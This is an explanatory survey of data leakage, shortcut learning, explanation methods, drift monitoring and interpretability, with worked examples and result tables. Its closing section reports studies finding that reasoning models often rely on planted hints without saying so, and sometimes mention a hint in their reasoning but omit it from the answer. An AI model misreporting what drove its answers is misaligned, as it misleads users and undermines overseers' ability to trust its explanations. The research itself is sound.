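| Column and its copies | Share of SHAP importance |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | 50.1% |
| Dissolved solids | 33.0% |
| Gas in the air | 9.4% |
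| Air humidity | 7.2% |
| Chlorine and turbidity (four columns, no copies) | 0.3% |

Neji and colleagues present the first four rows' total of 99.7% as evidence that SHAP can audit a dataset, but it is weak evidence because all 28 inputs either helped define the label or were copies of columns that did. Leaking columns were therefore bound to receive 100% of the importance. A more useful clue is that two thirds of the importance went to properties of the air. Anyone who knows about water should find it odd that a quality rating depends on humidity and hardly at all on chlorine, though they would still have to look up how the label was made to find the cause.

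The copies also had the same effect as in the bank example. The original temperature column had only about 27% of the total importance, while temperature and its copies together had 50%. When the researchers changed the SHAP variant or the rows, the ranking of individual columns changed, but the temperature columns as a group still ranked above dissolved solids.

The scores come from several different tests:

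| Task and data | Split | Macro-F1 of random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Water quality, first release, all rows | Random | 0.996 |
| The same without the 20 copies | Random | 0.987 |
| Water quality, first release, real rows only | Random | 0.9998 |
| Water quality, current release, eight columns | Random | 0.976 |
| The same | By time | 0.341 |
| Attack classification, current release | By time | 0.465 |

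The drop from 0.976 to 0.341 reveals a leak that the SHAP values could not show. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so with a random split, almost every test reading has a nearly identical one in the training data. The size of the drop is surprising, because a forest that had fully learned the labelling rule should have performed well on later readings too. It had probably learned the rule only for conditions like those in the training data.

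Neji and colleagues then dropped the old label and trained models to recognise attacks on the sensors instead. No model did better than a rule that always answers "normal". The test data contained 819 normal time windows and 123 with a replay attack, in which an attacker resends old readings. On these data, the rule's F1 is 0.93 for "normal" and 0 for "replay", an average of 0.465.

Leakage does not necessarily explain the whole difference between 0.9998 and 0.465, since the two numbers come from different tasks. The new task is also very hard to learn from this dataset, whose training set contains only 18 windows with a replay attack.

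### Court judgments that give away the result

People who build models to predict the outcomes of court cases usually have to train them on judgments, which judges write after they have decided. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Its models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claim would win, lose or end in some other way.

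A language model had written the summaries with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legal experts found language that gave away the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on these leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception was a model that used only single words as input, which makes sense because a phrase such as "claimant failed to" is much more revealing than any of its words alone.

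The best readable model gave a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these phrases as leaks without seeing the weights. The flagged phrases were more likely than the rest to have very large weights. Watson and colleagues then ran three experiments with the flagged phrases.

| Model | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
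| Trained on all, flagged phrases hidden in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

Two legal experts who got the same summaries scored about 51, so 4% of the phrases were enough to beat them. But hiding those phrases lowered the full model's score by only 1.4 points. The model clearly used the phrases, though it had plenty of other cues.

Watson and colleagues take the score of 61.62 as a sign that useful legal information remains after the leaks are removed. That may be true, but it depends on the list of 200 phrases being fairly complete, and there are reasons to doubt the list. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate each judged 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%. The language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase with a large weight was "unauthorised deduction from", which sounds like the name of a type of claim. If workers often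 win claims about unpaid wages, the phrase is legitimate evidence available before the hearing. Unflagged phrases may also still reveal results, and the retrained model could have switched to using those.

Documents written before the decision would provide a cleaner test. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance dropped when models used such documents. They point out that early documents may also lack facts that mattered to the judges, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Using language models as predictors may introduce another source of leakage, because their training data may include the published judgments.

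### Fake news and the Reuters style

In the tribunal data, people could point to the leaking phrases. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* audits a dataset where this is only partly possible. The dataset contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

| Information used by a simple classifier | F1 |
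|---|---|
| Subject field only, without the article | 1.000 |
| Article text | 0.994 |
| Text, duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Text, Reuters name removed | 0.989 |
| Text, both removed | 0.981 |
| Text, both removed, and the 1,000 strongest words deleted | 0.926 |

The subject field leaks the label perfectly because the real and fake articles use entirely different subject names, so any importance ranking would put it first. The word "Reuters" would also stand out, since it appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Only a search for copies, not an importance ranking, would reveal that 19.4% of the test articles in a random split also appeared word for word in the training data.

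After the cleaning, the largest weights belonged to words such as "said", "video", "featured" and "getty", and to the days of the week. Deleting these words would not solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows, because the remaining difference is in house style and is spread thinly over thousands of words. Under the narrow definition, this is a shortcut and not a leak, because future Reuters articles will be written in the same style.

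Splitting by date revealed a lot in the water data, but here it only lowered average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9964, because house styles barely changed over the period. When the training and test articles covered different subjects, average precision fell to 0.948. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifier on the random split but worse on new subjects, where its average precision fell to 0.871. Its F1 on validation data from the old subjects was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the failure.

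The audit also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change of format may partly explain the poor results. Still, a model that had learned to recognise false claims should have done better.

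### Label leakage inside an explanation

"Label leakage" also refers to a flaw in explanation methods, which can occur even if the data and the model are sound. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and similar methods explain one chosen class at a time and give low scores to features that are evidence against that class. If a person sees only the highest-scoring features, the class looks more likely than it is.

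Their example is a hospital note that contains the words "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. An explanation for "will return" could highlight "chest pain" but not "denies", which would make the chance appear to be 80%.

The problem is worse if the software explains the true outcome instead of the predicted one. Suppose every note mentions both "chest pain" and "walks well", and half of the patients return. Neither phrase helps predict who will return, because both appear in every note. But if the software highlights "chest pain" for patients who returned and "walks well" for those who did not, anyone who sees only the highlighted words can tell the outcome every time. An evaluation that rewards explanations for making the label easy to guess would give these explanations the highest score.

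Explaining the predicted class avoids revealing the true outcome in this way, but it can still exaggerate the model's confidence. Jethani and colleagues instead propose methods that favour features which, on their own, keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input. In the hospital note, such a method would tend to keep "denies", because dropping it moves the probability from 55% to 80%.

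## Monitoring explanations after deployment

All the checks described so far use data available before deployment. A model can pass them and still fail later, for example when a clinic replaces the X-ray machine that left the mark. Developers can catch such failures by tracking the model's explanations over time. The failures they can detect depend on the kind of change and on whether they ever learn the right answers.

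### Three kinds of change

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the label. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y)

Each kind of distribution shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the inputs (covariate shift) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A cough detector trained on hospital recordings receives recordings from phones |
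| Change in label frequency (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An epidemic makes a disease more common, but it looks the same on X-rays |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The price of an unchanged city flat falls during a pandemic |

The cough and flat examples come from Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). Usage of the terms varies, and *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) uses "concept drift" for all three rows of the table.

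The kinds also overlap. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of diseased X-rays and 20% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with a shadow is sick is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%. If an epidemic raises the share of sick patients to 50%, that probability rises to 80%. The disease looks the same on X-rays, but the right prediction for the same X-ray has changed.

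### With labels: explaining the error

If the correct answers become known soon after the predictions, developers can measure the model's error directly. But a rising error doesn't show which feature is responsible, and a problem that affects few cases may not raise the error noticeably. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) therefore calculates Shapley values for the model's error on each case instead of for its prediction. A feature with a negative value reduced the error, and one with a positive value increased it.

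In an invented hospital, operations last 90 minutes in room 6 and 60 minutes in room 13, with equally many in each. A model predicts the duration from the room alone. If the room is unknown, we average the squared error over both possible predictions. One is right and the other is 30 minutes off, so the expected squared error is 0.5 × 30² = 450.

| Room labels | Squared error, room known | Expected error, room unknown | Contribution of the room |
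|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 450 | −450 |
| Swapped | 900 | 450 | +450 |

The swap turns a helpful feature into a harmful one. Suppose the two rooms handle only 2% of operations at a larger hospital, where the average squared error is 3,600. The swap adds 0.02 × 900 = 18 to that average, an increase of 0.5%, which would be too small to notice among the usual fluctuations.

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures, each described by 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the plot for the room 6 feature jumped when the swap began.

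The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the error attributed to general anaesthesia spiked because a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records had corrupted the data for some procedures. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first, but gradually became less useful and finally increased it. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long ablation, a procedure for treating the condition, usually took, so the same recorded information now corresponded to a different duration, a change known as concept drift.

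Someone has to decide which of the 2,185 plots to examine. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 109 would raise one even if nothing had changed. The atrial fibrillation trend is very unlikely to be a false alarm, because its p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ is still only about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ after multiplying by 2,185 to correct for the number of plots. The plots also don't show why a feature has started to hurt the model's performance, so Lundberg and colleagues had to investigate the causes separately.

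The same method would work well for a shortcut. As long as a clinic's mark is associated with disease, it lowers the model's error. Once the association breaks, the mark's contribution to the error becomes positive. But the method requires labels. Hospitals learn the length of an operation the same day, whereas a bank waits months to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Mougan Navarro notes that a bank could get unbiased labels by granting loans to a random group of applicants, but that this has economic and social costs.

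### Without labels: comparing explanations

When new data has no labels, developers usually compare the new inputs or predictions with the old ones. Shanbhag and colleagues explain how both comparisons can mislead. Inputs can change in ways that don't affect the model's predictions. Combinations of features can also change, and alter the predictions, even if the distribution of each feature stays the same. Predictions can stay the same while the model reaches them differently. Shanbhag and colleagues imagine a face detector whose camera slowly rotates because of a faulty hinge. A robust model keeps detecting faces for a while, but its attributions move to other parts of the image, which could serve as an early warning.

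Explanation shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's attributions on old data and on new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, detect it in five steps:

1. Train the model on labelled data.
2. Compute its Shapley values for old cases that it did not train on.
3. Compute its Shapley values for the new cases, which need no labels.
4. Train a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to tell old cases from new ones using only their Shapley values.
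5. Measure the second classifier's AUROC (which the paper calls AUC) on cases held back from its training, and read its coefficients.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so the features affect the model's output in much the same way as before. A higher AUC indicates a shift. If the features' attributions are on comparable scales, the largest coefficients show which ones changed most clearly.

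Their simplest example is the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges swap. The Shapley values follow from the formula for linear models, with the old averages of 0.5 and 1.5 as the baseline.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Range of x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Predictions | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |
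| Shapley value of x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The predictions have the same triangular distribution in both periods, so a monitor that tracks only predictions detects no change. (The preprint calls the distribution uniform, but the sum of two independent uniform variables is most often near the middle of its range.) The Shapley values from the two periods don't overlap at all, so the second classifier reaches an AUC of 1. Its coefficients are positive for x₁ and negative for x₂, which correctly describes the swap.

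In this example, monitoring explanations has an advantage over monitoring predictions but not over monitoring inputs, since a plot of x₁ would also show that its range had moved. The alarm also doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate, because the true relation may still be y = x₁ + x₂.

### How explanation shift compares with simpler tests

Inputs are harder to monitor when only the correlation between them changes. Mougan Navarro trained boosted decision trees to predict y = x₁x₂ + x₃ from data in which x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, then gradually increased their correlation. In another experiment, on US income data, he gradually added people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitoring method's score and the size of the change, so 1 is ideal.

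| What the method compares | Growing correlation | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Rankings of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 |

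The Wasserstein distance measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into another. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test cannot detect a change in correlation between inputs when it is applied to one input at a time.

A short calculation explains most of the middle column. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shapley values that treat features as independent give each feature half of the product, x₁x₂ / 2. The mean of x₁x₂ equals the correlation, so as the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the mean Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.5, while the means of x₁ and x₂ stay at 0. A logistic regression without added product terms can separate two groups only if the mean of at least one feature differs, so it detects the change in the Shapley values but not in the inputs.

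This may be why the classifier trained on the inputs failed. A more flexible classifier, such as a set of decision trees, could have detected the correlation directly, so the advantage of monitoring explanations over monitoring inputs in this experiment depends partly on the choice of a simple classifier.

Comparing predictions by Wasserstein distance did almost as well as explanation shift in both experiments and requires no explanations. The scoring also favors methods whose output rises steadily as the change grows, so a method that reached its maximum at the first slight correlation would score worse, although many developers would prefer it.

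Unlike the simpler tests, explanation shift identifies the features involved and depends on the model. When Mougan Navarro added the new group, decision trees only one or two levels deep showed hardly any explanation shift, while more complex models did. A test on the inputs would have given the same result for every model.

He also trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and monitored them on data from 2018. For predicting income, California showed the smallest shift and Puerto Rico the largest, mainly because of place of birth. This result is plausible, but the results for commuting time are less consistent. The thesis reports the largest shift for Kansas, whereas the 2023 preprint reports it for Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the main feature, in what appears to be the same experiment. The ranking of states may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

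### Changes that leave the explanations untouched

A fixed model computes its output, and therefore its attributions, from the inputs alone. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of attributions, even if the labels change. For example, if doctors change the definition of a disease but see the same kinds of patient, a model trained on the old definition makes more mistakes, but its explanations do not change. As acknowledged in the thesis, explanation shift cannot detect pure concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy without further assumptions.

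*Explanation Shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), compared the Shapley values of a model trained on the relation y = x₁²x₂ with those of a new model trained on y = x₁x₂². The values differed although the distributions of the inputs and labels were unchanged. This does not show that the Shapley values of a fixed model in use would reveal such a change, because the new model had to be trained on new labels.

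Monitoring can sometimes detect a broken shortcut without labels, because the inputs may contain other evidence of the disease. Suppose the clinic in the lung example used to mark mostly sick patients' X-rays and now marks the same number, but mostly from healthy patients. Cloudiness, fever and marks are each as common as before, but the marks now tend to appear on clear lungs. The lung model is linear, so the average Shapley value of every feature stays the same, and a logistic regression can't distinguish the new data from the old. A classifier that uses combinations of features could detect the change. If the inputs contained no evidence of disease except the mark, no method could detect the broken shortcut without labels.

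### Training a model to recognise the time period

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, explain the change in the data instead of the deployed model. They use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution over time. Their method trains a new model to predict when each record was collected, then applies an ordinary explanation method to that model. It works because of Bayes' theorem:

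P(record given period) = P(record) × P(period given record) / P(period)

If nothing has changed, a record contains no information about its period, so a model trained to predict the period can only guess based on how many records each period has. If the model does better than that on held-out records, something has changed, and the features it uses indicate what.

When labels are available, developers can include them as another column, which makes concept drift detectable. Suppose half of all X-rays have a mark and half of all patients are sick in both periods, but the mark is associated with sickness in the old period and with health in the new one. Neither column alone reveals the period, but a marked X-ray from a healthy patient is probably from the new period. The time model must be able to learn such combinations.

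Hinder and colleagues tested how well this approach identifies the changed features. They took streams of 1,000 records, labels included, and altered one to five columns partway through. They then ranked the columns by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a column worsens the time model's performance. The table gives the AUROC for ranking changed columns above unchanged ones when the time model is a small neural network.

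| Alteration | One column changed | Five columns changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value set to zero | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Values shuffled among the records | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Shuffling a column keeps its values but breaks its association with the other columns, which resembles what happens when a shortcut fails. Shuffling was the hardest alteration to trace, with results close to chance for this network. A linear time model did no better than chance with this importance measure for any alteration, probably because it could not learn the combinations.

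The approach did better on a simulated water network, where it identified two faulty pressure sensors after some delay, although normal demand also changed the readings. It can also work with images, as in a stream of handwritten digits where 1, 3 and 4 were replaced by 7, 8 and 4. Counterfactual explanations tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8, and the time model gave the unchanged 4s a near 50% probability of belonging to either period.

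The time model can also learn a shortcut. If every record has a serial number that rises over time, the model will use that number and may fail to detect a change in the patients, so developers should remove such columns first. Even then, the explanation covers every change in the data, including changes in features that the deployed model ignores. Explanation shift filters out many of these changes, so the two methods can complement each other.

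### False alarms and the choice of Shapley values

How well explanation shift filters out irrelevant changes depends on the type of Shapley value. When Mougan and colleagues changed a feature that had no influence on the label, a test on the inputs raised an alarm, but the explanations and predictions stayed the same. However, that feature was independent of the others. Shapley values that account for correlations can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, like the clinic code in the earlier lung example, so a change in that feature can trigger an alarm.

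Recomputing the explanation's reference data causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ again, but both features now follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.

| Shapley values | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data with correlation 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference data with correlation 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

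Both rows show the same person, model and prediction. With correlated reference data, x₁ gets more credit because a high x₁ also suggests a high x₂, and x₂ then loses credit because it is lower than expected. Mougan and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the correlation changes. They calculate the new Shapley values with the new correlation, so part of the shift in those values comes from the reference data. To find out whether the new cases affect the model differently, developers should use the old reference data for both periods.

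LIME can replace Shapley values in the detector. Mougan Navarro found that LIME detected shifts about as well but took much longer to compute. Its explanations can also vary with how it defines the neighbourhood of a case, which could cause false alarms or hide a real shift.

With large samples, statistical tests raise alarms about differences too small to matter. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, with 50,000 cases in each period, flags a gap of less than one percentage point between the cumulative distributions. Developers therefore need a threshold for the size of a shift as well as for its statistical significance. They can estimate ordinary variation by running the detector on several periods when the model is known to have worked well.

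Updating a model can also change its explanations. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) uses the fact that attributions add up to the output minus a baseline. If that difference changes for a given case, at least one attribution must have changed, so a program can identify outdated explanations without recomputing them. But attributions can also change when the difference doesn't. For example, an update could move weight from one column to an identical copy, which would change both attributions but not the output. To separate changes in the model from changes in the data, developers can explain the same old cases with both versions of the model.

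Researchers are still working out whether such alarms are useful in practice. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that earlier work on monitoring attributions did not examine whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or by how much. *FMMO* (2026) compares local attributions with global drift to find models that are vulnerable to a change in the inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead presents D3M, a monitor meant to ignore harmless changes. The proof that D3M flags harmful changes relies on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

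Without such assumptions, someone has to label some new cases to find out whether the model has become less accurate. A random sample of 200 measures an accuracy of 80% to within about 6 percentage points, so it would usually reveal a drop from 90% to 80%. Developers can use an explanation alarm to decide when to label an extra sample and which features to examine. They also need to label samples at regular intervals, because pure concept drift does not trigger the alarm.

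## Finding shortcuts in language models

Text can reveal its own label, as the tribunal summaries and the fake-news articles did. The best-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of language understanding made up of pairs of sentences. Given the first sentence (the premise), a model has to decide whether the second (the hypothesis) is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Given only the hypothesis, a model should do no better than guessing.

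### Telltale words

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone and tested it on two popular NLI datasets.

| Test set | Always giving the most common label | Classifier without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
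| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. For SNLI, they received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many used the same tricks to save time. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was there, or that the people were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "sad". Such habits leave patterns in a dataset, which researchers call annotation artefacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

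To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every word and label:

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction is 1 if the word is as common with that label as in the whole dataset. Suppose each of the three labels covers a third of the data, and a word appears in 90 contradictions and in 5 hypotheses with each of the other labels. The fraction for contradiction is then 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7. To keep rare words from dominating the list, the researchers first added 100 to each count. This changes the word's counts to 190, 105 and 105, and lowers the fraction to 1.4. For a word with 9,000 contradictions in 10,000 uses, the fraction would only fall to about 2.65.

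No single word accounts for much of the classifier's score, since the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. Length was another clue, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral.

The classifier's success shows that SNLI contains shortcuts, but not that other models use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test questions into "easy" ones, which the classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests the model relied on the artefacts, although the hard questions may also require more difficult reasoning. The model must have used the premise too, because on the hard questions the artefacts mostly point to the wrong label.

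*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels without the premise in datasets written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also worked much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so the language models probably produce similar artefacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model without access to the premise was most confident about contradictions, where its main clues were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

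### Highlighted words and influential examples

Word attributions can expose single-word artefacts. If a model labels "Nobody is outside" a contradiction and nearly all the attribution falls on "nobody", a reader can suspect that the premise hardly mattered. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" in the same way.

Attributions are less useful when the clue is a relation between two sentences. For example, natural language inference (NLI) models tend to predict entailment if the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, a clue known as lexical overlap. Highlighting individual words does not show that the repetition mattered.

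Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared word attributions with rankings of training examples. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data, without retraining the model each time:

influence of z = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the training example z, and L(test) is its error on the test input, with the model's own prediction taken as the correct label. The gradients ∇ measure how these errors change with the model's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training error. A positive score means removing z should make the model less confident in its prediction.

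Han and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining BERT, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 NLI pairs with some examples removed. Removing the 10% with the highest scores lowered the model's confidence by an average of 11.6 percentage points, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

In one test pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. The most influential training pairs were about other subjects, but in all of them the two sentences shared many words. One supporting pair, for example, was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". The model may therefore have relied on the shared words to predict entailment, without having learned how the passive voice works.

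The researchers then looked for this pattern in other predictions. For each one, they fitted a curve to the training examples' influence and overlap. A high coefficient means that overlap was greatest among the examples that most strongly supported or opposed the prediction. On a diagnostic set in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, the average coefficient was 0.00328 when the model predicted entailment and 0.00330 when it did not, compared with 0.00065 on ordinary pairs.

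The two diagnostic results are almost identical, so the coefficient can't show whether overlap determined the model's answer. High-overlap test pairs may simply resemble high-overlap training pairs. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artefact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it.

The two kinds of explanation agreed fairly well on sentiment analysis, which often depends on single words, but not on NLI. Influence functions were slow, taking about ten minutes per prediction with only 10,000 training examples.

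### Labelling features inside the model

With word scores or training examples, a person still has to work out what the clue is. Another approach is to look for it in the model's activations. Single neurons are often too ambiguous for this, and the concept directions used on image models require labelled examples of a known property. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions without labels. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

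x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and its f measures how active the feature is. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the features do not reproduce. Training penalises both a large ε and a large total of the f values, so only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first plus four times the second gives (3, 4), with a total activity of 7. Five times the third also gives (3, 4), but with a total of 5. The penalty favours the second solution, which uses only one feature. A person can then label that feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

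*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this method to remove a shortcut from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The researchers estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They inspected the texts and words associated with each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted words associated with women. They then set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

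| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Removing the features nearly eliminated the shortcut, although nothing in the training data distinguished gender from profession. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced data.

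This is strong evidence that people can use labelled features to remove a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they can discover one, since the researchers had introduced the gender bias themselves and gendered words are easy to recognise. Another weakness is that a shortcut in the unexplained part ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, would have had no label.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test with a faster way of selecting features. The new method matched the accuracy of Marks and colleagues' method with fewer features, but again the shortcut was known in advance.

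### Do the features reveal unknown shortcuts?

*Position* (2025) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler baselines at detecting concepts specified in advance, but argues that they are still promising for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations that nobody has thought of.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a similar idea on data. The researchers planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian text with emoticons, in 0.1% to 1% of a collection of 10,000 texts. They recovered the planted combinations by searching for pairs of features that usually occurred together but had unrelated meanings. As a baseline, they asked a language model to list up to ten correlations in each batch of 1,000 texts. The model generally found each planted combination in at least one batch, but not reliably.

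The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because a batch contained only about one to ten planted texts of each kind, while the feature search covered the whole collection. The experiment also tested only whether features reveal patterns in a dataset, not which of those patterns a model uses.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), the most direct test for model behaviour, evaluated explanations of language models with counterfactual experiments, which change an input and check how the answer changes. Interpretability tools did not help, including on a model that wrote out its reasoning. Developers therefore have little reason yet to prefer these tools over reading a model's outputs and testing edited inputs.

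### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut and checking whether the model uses it and, if so, whether the reasoning mentions it.

The simplest shortcut is a hint, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", which *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses. Another is a biased answer order, in which option A is correct in every worked example before the question. Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied them to newer reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to the summary of their results in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often based their answers on a hint without mentioning it.

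The way researchers count these cases matters. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly on its own, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The test leaves out answers that don't change, because they provide no evidence that the model used the hint. It uses open-ended questions so that a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

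With multiple-choice questions, chance can distort the measured rate at which a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. For example, on a test with four options, 100 answers might switch to the hinted option and 20 to each of the other two wrong options. About 20 of the 100 switches would probably have happened without the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 40 of the 100 cases, the measured rate is 40%, but the rate among the 80 or so switches that the hint caused could be as high as 50%.

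*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were more likely than earlier models to mention cues that affected their answers. It cautions that this does not make them highly faithful in absolute terms, since a model may mention one cue and omit others that also affected its answer.

It also matters which text people read. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before answering with the answers themselves. The gap was largest for three models:

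| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

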